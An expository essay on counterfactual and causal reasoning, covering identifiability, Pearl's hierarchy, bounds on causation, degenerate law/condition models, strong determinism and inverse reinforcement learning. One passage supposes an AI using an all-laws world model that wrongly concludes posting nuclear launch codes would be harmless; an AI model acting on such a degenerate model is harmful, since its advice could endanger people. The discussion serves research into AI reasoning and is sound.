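On the *evidential* reading, the juror treats the defendant's absence from the brawl as a newly learned fact and cuts no causal arrows. The juror must then explain the causes of the brawl as well as its effects. Suppose the jury has seen the defendant's gang tattoo and knows that every member of the gang joined in. The juror may have to imagine that somebody tattooed him in his sleep. On the causal reading, he can still be a gang member, but only as an exception to the rule that every member joined in. If the brawl was an initiation ceremony, so that taking part made him a member, the arrow runs from the brawl to membership, and cutting the causes of the brawl leaves that arrow in place.

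The *closest-world* reading lets the juror change the observations too. In the nearest world without the brawl, perhaps the journalist said nothing about it and the defendant has no tattoo. This world is easy to reason about, but "nearest" is difficult to define because it requires some measure of distance between worlds.

Setting aside the brawl is harder if the juror is an old friend of the defendant who watched him plan it and saw it happen. Removing the brawl would mean removing years of memories. On the *closest-model* reading, the juror instead reasons like an ordinary juror who does not know the defendant. Which model is closest depends on the purpose of the question. Here the purpose is a fair trial, so the juror should set aside private knowledge of the brawl but keep the other evidence properly before the court.

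### What people hold fixed

Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested how much people rely on the actual case when they answer what-if questions (*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, 2026). They taught 47 students at New York University about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually causes B, and either B or C can cause D. After passing a test on these relations, each student gave 23 probability judgments about mice in general, such as the chance that a mouse without B has A. The students then saw the hormones of five particular mice and answered 22 counterfactual questions about them, such as how likely A would have been if B "had been observed to be absent". They also gave 11 ratings of how responsible one hormone was for the presence or absence of D.

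The researchers fitted four models to each student's 56 judgments:

- The **extended structural model** starts like Pearl's procedure, by inferring the background variables from the actual case. It then averages their probabilities before and after that inference, using a weight *s*, called stability. If a background factor had a probability of 0.50 beforehand and 1 afterwards, an *s* of 0.5 gives it 0.75. An *s* of 1 uses the evidence in full, and an *s* of 0 ignores it.
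- The **exogenous sampler** also infers the background variables, but then simulates a limited number of random changes to them. With few changes, the result stays close to the actual case.
- The **counterfactual mutation sampler** starts from the observed hormones and changes those directly, without using background variables.
- The **baseline** ignores the actual mouse and treats every counterfactual as a question about mice in general.

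| Model | Average correlation with a student's judgments | Students it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Extended structural model | 0.676 | 39.6% |
| Exogenous sampler | 0.675 | 29.2% |
| Counterfactual mutation sampler | 0.612 | 10.4% |
| Baseline | 0.566 | 20.8% |

(The percentages correspond to 48 students, not the 47 that the paper reports.)

Most students took the actual mouse into account, but less fully than Pearl's procedure requires. The median *s* was 0.264, so a typical student gave evidence about that mouse roughly a quarter of the weight that the procedure does. Students varied widely, and some ignored the actual mouse almost completely. The two best models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with the group's average counterfactual judgments, but an average correlation of only 0.64 with individual students' judgments.

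In these questions, Rehder and colleagues asked what would have been true if someone had *observed* a different hormone level. That wording invites backtracking, such as reasoning that B might have been absent because A was. The researchers did not ask what would have happened if someone had removed B, so the experiment does not show whether people reason about interventions as do(X = x) requires.

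The models' errors still hint at what people hold fixed. In two of the mice, B was absent and C was present, and the students judged how likely D would have been without C. The best models assigned a substantial probability to B being present in the hypothetical case, where it could have caused D. The students rated D less likely than the models did, as though they had kept B absent because it was absent in the actual mouse.

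## Checking whether the data settle the answer

To answer a what-if question, we need the right equations as well as a decision about what to change. People usually have to infer the equations from data, and more than one set may fit. To check whether the data settle the answer, we can look for two models that fit all the data but give different answers. One such pair is enough to show that the quantity in question is not identifiable, meaning that the data don't settle its value, and Shpitser and Pearl use this test in their proofs. Proving that a quantity is identifiable takes more work, because it means showing that no such pair exists.

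### Models that agree on every observation

Suppose a porch light and a security camera always go on and off together. Let X be 1 when the light is on, and let Y be 1 when the camera is recording. Half the time both are 1, and half the time both are 0. Let U be a hidden variable that behaves like a fair coin. At least two models fit:

- In the *copying model*, X = U and Y = X. The light switches on the camera.
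- In the *common-cause model*, X = U and Y = U. A hidden motion sensor switches on both.

Suppose someone unscrews the bulb, which is do(X = 0). The camera then never records under the copying model, but still records half the time under the common-cause model. The models also give different answers about single past cases. If the light had been off on a night when both devices were on, the camera would have been off under the copying model but still recording under the common-cause model.

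The models make the same predictions about everything an observer could see, so watching the porch for another year would not help us choose between them, but an experiment would. If the camera is always off when we turn the light off, and always on when we turn the light on, we can reject the common-cause model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use the copying model to show that experiments sometimes settle every counterfactual too. If Y always takes the value we give X, no background condition can make Y take a different value.

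A lack of correlation can mislead as well. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that has no correlation with recovery but still helps. Their model amounts to four equally common types of patient:

| Takes the treatment by choice | Recovers | Would recover if made to take it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

Half of the patients who take the treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't. A treatment with no effect would produce the same data. But giving this treatment to everybody would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4, because it helps only patients who do not choose it.

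### Models that agree on every experiment

Experiments can also leave a question open. Suppose a researcher assigns X by tossing a coin, and let U be another fair coin, independent of the first. Consider two models of Y:

- In the *no-effect model*, Y = U.
- In the *reversal model*, Y = X xor U, which means that Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match.

Under both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time. Y is 1 half the time whether the researcher sets X to 0 or to 1, and setting Y has no effect on X. So no experiment on X and Y can distinguish the models, however many times the researcher repeats it.

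When X = 1 and Y = 1, the two models give opposite answers about what Y would have been if X had been 0. Under the no-effect model, U must be 1, so Y would still have been 1. Under the reversal model, Y is 1 only when X and U differ, so U must be 0, and Y would have been 0 if X had been 0. The answers differ because the models divide the same case into different laws and different conditions.

These are the two models of the earlier trial in which half of each group died. Now suppose a share *s* of cases follow the reversal rule and the rest follow the no-effect rule. The results of every experiment are the same for any *s* from 0 to 1, but the probability that Y would have been 0 in our case is *s*.

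Someone who could measure U could tell the models apart, because when X and U are both 1, Y is 1 under the no-effect model and 0 under the reversal model.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that gaps like these are normal. Their theorem covers models with no loops and finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values. Two models *agree at a level* of Pearl's hierarchy if they assign the same probability to every statement at that level. For a given true model, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model at the lower level also agrees at the higher level. Complete data from the lower level would then be enough to answer every question at the higher one.

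According to the *causal hierarchy theorem*, the levels almost never collapse. Bareinboim and colleagues make this precise by grouping together models that agree about all counterfactuals and representing each group as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points at which any collapse occurs have a total volume (Lebesgue measure) of zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space has zero probability of a collapse.

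"Almost never" allows exceptions, just as a line drawn on a square has no area but still contains points. The copying model is one exception, since experiments on it settle every counterfactual. The step from observations to interventions has no exceptions, because for any model, some other model matches all its observations but predicts a different result for some intervention.

The proof for the step from interventions to counterfactuals resembles the mixture of the no-effect and reversal models. It takes two settings of the background variables that lead to different values of some hypothetical outcome, and swaps those values with a small probability. The swap doesn't change the results of any experiment, but it changes which outcomes are paired in the same individual.

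The theorem depends on using volume to measure how many models there are. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a version that uses closeness instead. Each point in the paper's space is a complete set of experimental results, and two points are close if their probabilities are nearly equal. A subset of this space is *nowhere dense* if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses the subset. A *meager* set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. The paper proves that the points that settle every counterfactual form a meager set. This version also allows infinitely many variables.

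It follows that statistical tests cannot verify any assumption strong enough to let us infer all counterfactuals from experiments. Ibeling and Icard define verification generously. They require only a series of tests that wrongly accepts a false assumption no more often than some fixed error rate, and that accepts a true one with a probability approaching 1 as the data grow. Even a researcher who could sample from every conceivable experiment could not verify an assumption this strong by that standard.

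For example, suppose the camera has matched the light in a million experiments. Assuming that it always does would settle every counterfactual about the two devices. But the experiments also fit a camera that fails once in a billion times. No number of matches can verify the assumption, although a single mismatch would refute it.

The theorems rule out an exact answer from experiments alone, but neither shows that the remaining uncertainty is large. If the camera fails to match the light at most once in a million times, whether the light is set to on or off, then on a night when both were on, the probability that the camera would have been off without the light is above 99.999%. A nearly exact answer like this may be good enough.

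The theorems also don't show how often levels collapse in practice, because real systems aren't random draws from a space of models. Engineers, for example, deliberately build devices whose outputs follow exactly from their inputs. Causal inference is also still possible despite the theorems. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that some of the best-known results in the field combine lower-level data with modest assumptions to answer higher-level questions. For instance, if we know that the light comes on before the camera and that they have no common cause, we can reject the common-cause model without an experiment.

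### Counterfactuals that experiments can settle

When the levels do not collapse, at least one higher-level question remains open, but others may have definite answers. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors cannot see resistance, but they usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom happen to be resistant.

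In this example, the drug lowers survival. If everyone took it, 25% of patients would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. But the drug looks helpful in the data, where 29% of patients take it and 74% of them survive, compared with 32% of the other patients.

What would have happened to the patients who didn't take the drug if they had taken it? This is a counterfactual question about a particular group, but simple arithmetic answers it. If everyone took the drug, the overall survival rate of 25% would be a weighted average of the rates in the two groups:

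0.25 = 0.29 × 0.74 + 0.71 × r.

Here r is the unknown share of untreated patients who would have survived with the drug. Solving for r gives about 5%. The same calculation for survival without the drug shows that about 60% of the patients who took it would have survived anyway.

| | Patients who took the drug | Patients who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with the drug | 74% | 5% |
| Survival without the drug | 60% | 32% |

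The drug would be a disaster as a policy for everyone, but the doctors gave it mostly to the right people.

Shpitser and Pearl note that this method works whenever the treatment has only two values. With three treatments, each overall rate would be an average that includes two unknown rates, and one equation could not determine both. Yang and Bareinboim's *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* discusses a more direct method called counterfactual randomisation. Researchers record which treatment each person would naturally take, then assign one that may differ. This lets them measure how people who would have chosen one treatment respond to another.

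For more complicated questions, Shpitser and Pearl provide an algorithm that uses a diagram of which variables affect which. If the diagram and experimental results together determine the answer to a counterfactual question, the algorithm returns a formula for calculating it from those results. If the algorithm fails, no such formula exists. In one of Shpitser and Pearl's examples, it finds a formula for the earlier question of how a patient would respond to a different dose, given how a symptom responds to a second drug.

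If the question also includes the actual outcome, the data may again fail to settle the answer. Suppose we ask what share of the patients who went without the drug *and died* would have survived with it. We know that 5% of all the patients who went without the drug would have survived with it, but not how many of that 5% died. The answer could be anywhere from 0, if none of them died, to about 7%, if all of them did, since 68% of the patients who went without the drug died. In the full model used by Bareinboim and colleagues, the true figure is about 2%, but we need the model's equations to calculate it.

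### Finding bounds

When the data do not fix an answer, they may still confine it to a range. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, 70% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover. Statisticians use the term *probability of necessity* for the fraction of recovered treated patients who would not have recovered without the treatment.

There are four types of patient, according to what would happen with and without treatment. Write *a* for the share who would recover either way, *b* for the share whom the treatment helps, *c* for the share whom it harms, and *d* for the share who would not recover either way. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of types, apart from chance differences that become negligible in a large trial. The results therefore mean that

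- a + b = 0.70
- a + c = 0.40
- a + b + c + d = 1

The treated patients who recovered are of type *a* or *b*, and the treatment made the difference only for type *b*. The probability of necessity is therefore b/(a + b), or b/0.70.

There are four unknowns and only three equations, so the trial does not determine *b*. But no share can be negative. Since c = 0.40 − a, *a* can be at most 0.40, and since d = a − 0.10, *a* must be at least 0.10. So b = 0.70 − a lies between 0.30 and 0.60, and the probability of necessity lies between 0.30/0.70 and 0.60/0.70, or about 43% and 86%.

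| Type of patient | Smallest possible *b* | Largest possible *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way (*a*) | 40% | 10% |
| Helped by treatment (*b*) | 30% | 60% |
| Harmed by treatment (*c*) | 0% | 30% |
| Does not recover either way (*d*) | 30% | 0% |
| Probability of necessity | 43% | 86% |

Both extremes fit the trial exactly, so a larger trial would not narrow the range. A court could not determine from these results alone whether the treatment more likely than not caused a patient's recovery.

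We can get a single answer by assuming that the treatment never harms anyone, which is known as *monotonicity*. Then c = 0, so a = 0.40 and b = 0.30, and the probability of necessity is about 43%. Although this assumption is favourable to the treatment, it gives the lowest possible probability of necessity. If the treatment harms nobody, all the patients who would recover without it also recover with it, and they make up 40 of every 70 treated patients who recover.

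Monotonicity is a claim about individuals, and the trial cannot confirm it. The same results fit both a treatment that harms nobody and one that harms 30% of patients. The results could have refuted monotonicity if fewer treated than untreated patients had recovered.

Measuring more about the patients can narrow the range, and can also expose a false assumption. Suppose that half the patients have some blood marker, and that the recovery rates are:

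| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 100% | 20% |
| Without the marker | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone | 70% | 40% |

All treated patients with the marker recover, so the treatment harms none of them and helps exactly 80%. Among patients without the marker, it helps between 0% and 40%. Over the whole trial, *b* is therefore between 0.40 and 0.60, and the probability of necessity is between about 57% and 86%. The court can now conclude that a typical recovery was probably due to the treatment. The earlier figure of 43% is outside this range because monotonicity is false here. The treatment lowers the recovery rate of patients without the marker.

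### Assumptions that settle every counterfactual

The drug and trial examples each concern one question. In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) look for assumptions under which every model that fits the data gives the same answer to every counterfactual question.

We don't need to recover the true background variables to answer all these questions. In the homework model, for example, we could replace U₃, the unexplained influences on the exam score, with V = 50 + 10U₃ and write

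Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + (V − 50)/10.

This model gives the same answers as the original because it only changes the scale. Chen and Du call two models *exogenously isomorphic* if they share a causal order and each background variable in one can be translated separately, one-to-one, into its counterpart in the other. The translation must turn the first model's distribution of background variables into the second's and leave the result of each equation unchanged. They prove that such models agree on every counterfactual.

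The no-effect and reversal models fail this test. To make Y = X xor U give the same results as Y = U, we would have to keep the values of U when X = 0 and swap them when X = 1, so no single translation works for both values of X.

Chen and Du then give conditions that guarantee an isomorphism between any two models that satisfy them. In the simplest case, where each variable is a single number on a continuous scale, the conditions are:

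- We know an order in which causes come before their effects.
- The background variables for different equations are independent, so no hidden factor affects two of the observed variables.
- We know the full distribution of the observed variables, and its density is positive everywhere.
- Each variable always increases with its own background variable, whatever values the other variables take, or always decreases with it.

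Given these conditions, observations alone settle every counterfactual, and we don't need to know the form of the equations.

The earlier student had X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. Among students with the same encouragement and homework, scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. The student is 0.75 above the mean, at about the 77th percentile. Because scores always rise with U₃, the student would have been at the same percentile among students with the same encouragement and H = 2. Those students have a mean score of 1.15, so their 77th percentile is about 1.90. This matches the answer from the equations, but we needed only the distribution of scores to get it.

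The last condition does most of the work here. Consider a model in which the sign of U₃ flips when homework exceeds 1.5:

- Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U₃ if H ≤ 1.5
- Y = 0.7X + 0.4H − U₃ if H > 1.5

The distribution of U₃ is symmetric around 0, so this model matches the original on every observation and every experiment. But it implies that the student would have scored 1.15 − 0.75 = 0.40 with H = 2. The model describes students who do unusually well with little homework and unusually badly with a lot. To rule it out, we need to know something about students that is not in the data.

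Chen and Du also build neural networks that satisfy the conditions on order, independence and direction by design, and train them to match the observed distribution. Such a network gives a definite answer to every counterfactual question even if the real system does not meet the conditions, so its answers are only as reliable as its assumptions.

### Testing models on a system we can rerun

We cannot test how a patient would have done on the other treatment, because the patient cannot go back and try it. With some systems, though, we can repeat a case under the same background conditions. We can give a neural network an image, change one detail, and run the same network again, so we can test counterfactuals about it with an ordinary experiment.

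Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, use this kind of experiment to find out when models that fit the same observations will also agree about interventions. Their method, Interventional Separation Selection, works as follows:

1. Collect all the candidate models that fit the observations.
2. Find the cheapest intervention on which at least two candidates disagree. An intervention costs more the further it departs from the observed case.
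3. Carry out the intervention on the real system, and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree about every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost.

If the true model was among the original candidates, the remaining models agree with the real system on all those interventions, including untried ones. Several models may remain, but their differences don't affect the answers to questions within the cost limit.

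No method that uses only observations can offer the same guarantee. Suppose two candidate models fit all the observations but disagree on 40% of interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that any method limited to observations then has an expected error rate of at least 20% for some system that fits the data. More observations of the same kind do not lower this figure.

One test of the method used images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit was below 5, it selected the left of the other two digits; otherwise it selected the right one. The correct label was 1 if the selected digit was 5 or more. In the observed images, small digits were close to green and large digits close to red, so a network could get the right label from either shape or colour.

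Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the correct shape-based label 26% of the time, because they had learned to rely on colour. When one digit in ten had a random colour, more training data did help, and the error rate on edited images fell to 3%.

The researchers then audited 18 networks, using ten images for each. They could recolour a digit or swap it for one of the other size, and they counted two predictions as agreeing if the output probabilities were within 0.05. At a cost limit of 0.5, the method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, with a total cost of 4.0. Choosing interventions at random with the same stopping rule had a total cost of 33.9.

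For 15 of the networks, the candidates were designed to include a correct description, and for 96% of the images they did. In all 1,728 runs on those images, the surviving models matched the network on every permitted intervention. On the remaining images, 12% of the guarantees were false.

The other three networks had a route that none of the candidate models included. It bypassed an internal unit that was supposed to represent the pointer, but every candidate implied that changing this unit would affect the output. Because the candidates all made the same mistake, they gave no reason to test for it. When the researchers allowed interventions on the unit and raised the cost limit to 1, 97% of the runs ended in a false guarantee.

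Random checks can catch such mistakes because they work even when the candidates agree. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees. If the candidates are wrong about one intervention in ten, about 30 random checks give a 95% chance of finding an error, but it takes about 3,000 if they are wrong about one in a thousand.

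## Models that put everything into the laws or everything into the conditions

Someone who knows nothing about how a system works can still write down two models that fit its whole history. In the notation E = L(C), one puts the entire history into L, and the other puts it into C. Both are *degenerate decompositions*, which reproduce the history by putting all its content into one part and leaving the other part empty or trivial. Kokotajlo described both in his 2019 reply to Armstrong and Mindermann:

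- In the *all-laws model*, C is empty and L is the law "E happens".
- In the *all-conditions model*, C is E itself and L returns its input unchanged.

### What would have followed a start of 5?

Suppose the whole history of a small system is 3, 6, 12, 24, 48. In the intended decomposition, the only condition is the starting number, and the law is that each number is twice the one before. What would have happened if the starting number had been 5?

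| Model | Conditions | Law | History with a start of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 3 | Each number is twice the one before | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 |
| All-laws | None | "3, 6, 12, 24, 48 happens" | 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| All-conditions | 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 | Return the conditions unchanged | 5, 6, 12, 24, 48 |

We can give the all-laws model's law a 5 as input, but the law ignores inputs, so the history still begins with 3 and contradicts the supposition. In the all-conditions model, we can change the first number to 5, but no rule connects it to the others, so they stay as they were.

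Intervening does not help. Suppose we write the all-laws model as an SCM with a separate equation for each number, such as X₁ = 3 and X₂ = 6. Then do(X₁ = 5) replaces the first equation and leaves the other four unchanged. The result is 5, 6, 12, 24, 48, the same wrong answer the all-conditions model gives.

A model can also mislead us without being degenerate. One example is the law "Double each time if the start is 3; otherwise repeat the start." With a start of 3, it reproduces the history, which depends on both the law and the condition. With a start of 5, it gives 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. Kokotajlo mentions a similar possibility in physics, a law with a clause under which a certain rare interaction creates infinite energy. If that interaction never occurs, even a complete history of the universe is consistent with the clause.

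A law that looks less contrived than that one can also be wrong. The law "Add 3, then 6, then 12, then 24" fits the history too, and starting from 5, it gives 5, 8, 14, 26, 50. If the numbers are counts of cells in a dish, the doubling law describes cells that divide every hour, while the addition law describes a technician who adds cells on a fixed schedule. We can't tell which law is right from the five numbers alone.

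### The launch codes

Kokotajlo imagined an AI that does science for us and has settled on the all-laws model of the world. We ask it whether anyone would have launched a nuclear missile if we had posted the launch codes on the internet. The AI changes the conditions but keeps the law "E happens", and still predicts E. E includes no launch, so the AI concludes that posting the codes would have been fine.

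The claim that E would still have happened is false even if nobody would have launched a missile. E is a history in which nobody posted the codes, so it can't be what would have happened if somebody had. At the very least, some people would have seen the codes and officials would have rushed to change them. A good model might also predict no launch, perhaps because the officials would have acted in time, but it would base that prediction on the effects of the posting. In the all-laws model, nothing depends on the condition we changed, so it would give the same answer if we asked about pressing the launch button.

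The all-conditions model is no safer. If the codes were put on a web page, it would keep every other event as it was and so predict that nobody reads them.

We can check for this fault using the standard definition of counterfactual dependence, set out in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025). A variable Y depends on a different variable X in a particular case if an intervention that changes X to some other value would change Y. Neither degenerate model contains any such dependence. A lack of dependence between two particular variables can be correct, as with the porch light and the camera that share a motion sensor. But when a model has no dependence anywhere, we can't learn anything about the case from its answer of "no effect".

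The check does not catch the rigged doubling law, because that law does make the later numbers depend on the start, but in the wrong way.

### Is prediction enough?

One objection to Kokotajlo's comparison was that science does not need the intended decomposition. A machine that helps people get what they want has to know what they want, because it is supposed to do better than they would alone. According to the objection, a scientist only wants to predict E, and both degenerate models reproduce E exactly.

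Kokotajlo agreed that prediction is normally enough in science, but gave two replies. One was that nobody has the whole of E. We have a record up to the present, and a model that fits it may still predict the future wrongly. Suppose we have seen only 3, 6, 12. An all-laws model of the full history has to list two more numbers, and a list that ends in 24, 48 fits the record no better than one that ends in 7, 7. So degenerate models can be bad at prediction too. But this reply does not apply once the record is complete, and Armstrong and Mindermann had assumed complete knowledge of the person's policy.

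The other reply applies even to a complete record. If physicists knew the result of every experiment that anyone will ever perform, they would still need laws and conditions to work out what would have happened otherwise. A government deciding whether to publish a secret also needs to compare two futures. A perfect forecast of E would include only the future that contains the government's actual choice, so it would not show whether the other option was better.

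Another participant in the exchange pointed out that predictions and counterfactuals use almost the same method. To predict, we apply the laws to an actual condition, and to answer a what-if question, we apply them to a counterfactual one. We can therefore use a formula that predicts the tides from the moon's position to work out what the tides would be if the moon were somewhere else, as long as the formula still holds there. A printed list of every tide that ever occurs would be just as accurate about the actual tides, but we could not use it to work out the tides for a moon in a different place.

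### Adding the supposed event to the data

We might be able to answer what-if questions without dividing the world into laws and conditions. A commenter suggested using a sequence predictor, which estimates what comes next in a record. The theoretical ideal is *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every program that could have produced the record so far and gives shorter programs more weight. To ask about the launch codes, we would add a video of someone posting them to the end of all our data and let the predictor continue from there.

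The number sequence shows one problem with this. Suppose we add a 5 after 3, 6, 12, 24, 48. If the predictor treats the 5 as the start of a new run, it will continue with 10, 20, 40, 80, which is what we want. But the 5 is also evidence that the numbers do not always double. A short program that fits all six numbers might repeat them in a loop, which would make the next number 3. A what-if question is supposed to hold the laws fixed, but the predictor may revise them to fit the supposition.

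A second problem is that the predictor treats any event we add to the record as something we observed, even if we caused it. If we add "the light is off tonight" to a long record of the porch light and the camera, the predictor will predict that the camera is off. As in the common-cause model, that can be wrong if the light is off because we unscrewed the bulb. We could add "someone has unscrewed the bulb" instead, but then the predictor would need information about what unscrewing a bulb affects, which this record does not contain.

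The same goes for the launch codes. Governments guard them closely, so a video of someone posting them suggests that something unusual has already happened, such as a mutiny, or that the video is a hoax. The predictor might forecast a war because of the mutiny, or an ordinary day because the codes are fake. Neither forecast describes what would have happened if we had posted the real codes in otherwise normal circumstances.

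Questions about the past are harder still. Suppose you bet on tails and the coin lands heads. If you had bet on heads, you would have won, because your bet does not affect the coin. If we add "you bet on heads" to the end of the record, the predictor will treat it as a second bet and forecast a new toss. If we cut the record off before your bet and add the new bet, the predictor no longer has the result of the toss, so it gives you a 1/2 chance of winning. To get the right answer, we have to use the result as evidence about the coin first and then change the bet, as in Pearl's three-step procedure.

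The proposal can work for questions about interventions when seeing and setting agree, for example when a coin toss decided who received a treatment in the recorded cases. But to answer what-if questions correctly in general, the predictor's program would have to change the events that depend on the supposed event and hold the others fixed, which requires the same decomposition in another form.

### When the true laws allow only one history

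Physicists usually treat the initial state of a system as a condition because it differs from one application of a theory to the next. Cosmology has only one universe to describe, so the division between laws and conditions is less clear. A commenter on the philosophy blog post *Quantum physics, free will, and determinism…* (Leiter Reports, 2024) noted that many cosmological theories specify the initial state as well as the laws, and that some abandon the distinction entirely.

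If the laws also fix the initial state, the true theory of the universe may look much like the all-laws model. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen has studied this possibility in detail, starting from an idea of the physicist Roger Penrose. In *Strong Determinism*, Chen (2024) calls a theory *strongly deterministic* if its fundamental laws are compatible with exactly one possible world.

Ordinary determinism requires less, because it does not fix the initial state. The doubling law, for example, is deterministic but allows a different history for every starting number. If we add a second law, "The first number is 3", only one history remains.

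We can make any deterministic theory strongly deterministic by adding a law that states the exact initial state. In a Newtonian universe of N particles, that law would list 6N numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum. A theory could also list its permitted histories, and if it listed only one, it would be the all-laws model. Chen rejects such theories because their laws are too complicated.

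The more interesting cases have short laws and rich histories. Chen describes an imaginary two-dimensional universe, the Mandelbrot world, in which a single rule determines where there is matter. Each point corresponds to a complex number *c*. The rule starts with z = 0 and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c. There is matter at the point if the results stay within some bound, and none if they grow without limit. For c = −1 the results alternate between 0 and −1, so there is matter. For c = 1 they are 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on, so there is none. The rule generates an endlessly intricate pattern without any initial state.

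Chen's realistic example is a version of many-worlds quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. The standard theory allows many initial quantum states of the universe, but Chen's version, the Everettian Wentaculus, has a simple law that allows only one. If many-worlds theories can make sense of probability, which Chen doubts but grants for the sake of argument, this theory makes the same predictions as versions that allow many initial states. Experiments alone would then never settle whether strong determinism is true. According to Chen's book *Laws of Physics* (2023), the physicist James Hartle went further and suggested that a physical theory must be strongly deterministic.

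In *The Cosmic Void*, Chen (2020) considers a universe with no fundamental matter, in which strongly deterministic laws account for all the facts about tables and chairs. This is almost literally a model whose conditions are empty and whose law is "E happens".

### What-if questions under strong determinism

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) notes that Pearl considered ordinary determinism necessary for defining counterfactuals. But the background variables in his models could have had other values, whereas under strong determinism the laws fix those values too.

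The effect on counterfactuals depends on which alternative worlds we count as accessible. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2025) quotes Lewis's condition for "If A had happened, C would have happened" to be non-vacuously true. Some accessible world with both A and C must be more similar to ours than any world with A but not C. If no accessible world contains A, the statement is *vacuously* true, whatever C is.

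Suppose the only accessible worlds are those that obey our laws. Under strong determinism, there is just one such world, and nobody posts the launch codes in it. Then "If we had posted the codes, there would have been a war" and "If we had posted the codes, there would have been no war" are both true. The all-laws model gave one false answer, whereas the answers here are useless because every answer is true.

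The same problem affects causation. On a simple counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would have happened given the first and would not have happened without it. For any two events that both occurred, the first requirement is met because they occurred, and the second is met vacuously. Every event therefore causes every other event, including earlier ones.

Scientific American's *What does quantum mechanics say about the existence of free will?* quotes Chen as saying that under strong determinism counterfactuals become "meaningless or trivial or vacuous". On Leiter Reports, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane objected that counterfactuals are always relative to some kind of possibility. Even if physics allows only one history, others are logically possible, and we can use those to evaluate what-if questions. Chen replied that we can define counterfactuals this way but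 should not use them to make decisions. For example, if every logical possibility counts, we can no longer say that a person very close to the sun would evaporate. Clarke-Doane asked why that would follow, and Chen conceded that it might not if we added only a few possibilities.

In the same discussion, Chen described the philosopher Marc Lange's account of laws, which rules out strong determinism by definition. Lange holds, roughly, that the laws are the truths that would still have held under any supposition consistent with them, and that they do not entail every fact about the universe. Chen considers ruling out strong determinism a weakness, because strong determinism is coherent and has scientific support.

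Chen's paper lists three ways to recover causes and counterfactuals, without endorsing any of them. One is to accept that all events depend on one another but use the low-entropy state of the early universe to give causation a direction. Your breakfast would then no longer cause the fall of Rome, but the fall of Rome would still cause everything that has happened since, including your breakfast. This would not help us answer the question about the launch codes.

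Another option is to compare different parts of the one universe. In a many-worlds universe, Suzy throws a rock and a window breaks in some branches, while in others she does not throw it and the window stays whole. But if we used every branch in which someone posts the launch codes, we would include some in which a mutiny came first, and would again be seeing instead of setting. We would need branches that match ours until shortly before the posting.

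The remaining option is to allow *counterlegals*, suppositions that break the laws. This is less radical than it sounds, since even Lewis's closest worlds have slightly different laws from ours, as *Hyperdeterminism?* (2025) points out. Chen suggests limiting the alternatives to those in the mathematical spaces that physicists use to describe possible states.

In the number example, the two laws are "The first number is 3" and "Each number is twice the one before." To work out what would happen if the first number were 5, we drop the first law and keep the second, which gives 5, 10, 20, 40, 80. The first law makes 3 the only physically possible start, but we treat the start as a condition when we ask the what-if question. The Everettian Wentaculus also has one law for the initial state and another for how the state changes, so we could treat it the same way. The single law "3, 6, 12, 24,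 48 happens" does not divide like this, and the rule of the Mandelbrot world does not seem to either.

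## Dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward

Behaviour depends on what a person wants and on how well they pursue it. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy playing, or may want money and overestimate the odds of winning. An assistant should remind them to buy the ticket in the first case and talk them out of it in the second, but the behaviour is the same in both.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Most IRL methods assume that the person acts optimally or makes only random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as planning only for the short term, which these methods will misinterpret. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what we can infer about the reward without assuming how rational the person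 is.

### A policy as the output of a planner

Their model has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and known probabilities for how each action leads to the next state. A reward function R gives every action in every state a number from −1 to 1. A policy π gives one action for each state. A planner p takes a reward function as input and returns a policy, so a person with planner p and reward function R behaves according to

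π = p(R).

This has the same form as E = L(C). The planner corresponds to the laws, the reward function to the conditions, and the policy to the history. A planner returns a policy for every possible reward function, including ones the person does not have, just as laws can apply to conditions that never occurred. The planner contains all the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses of memory.

The pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. A policy fixes one action for each state, but a state can include everything that has happened so far. The same policy can therefore include ordering fish on Monday and steak on Tuesday, because the person is in a different state each time.

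The machine in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem already has the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in states that never arise. Watching the person for longer would therefore give it no new information.

### Any reward fits any policy

The paper's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

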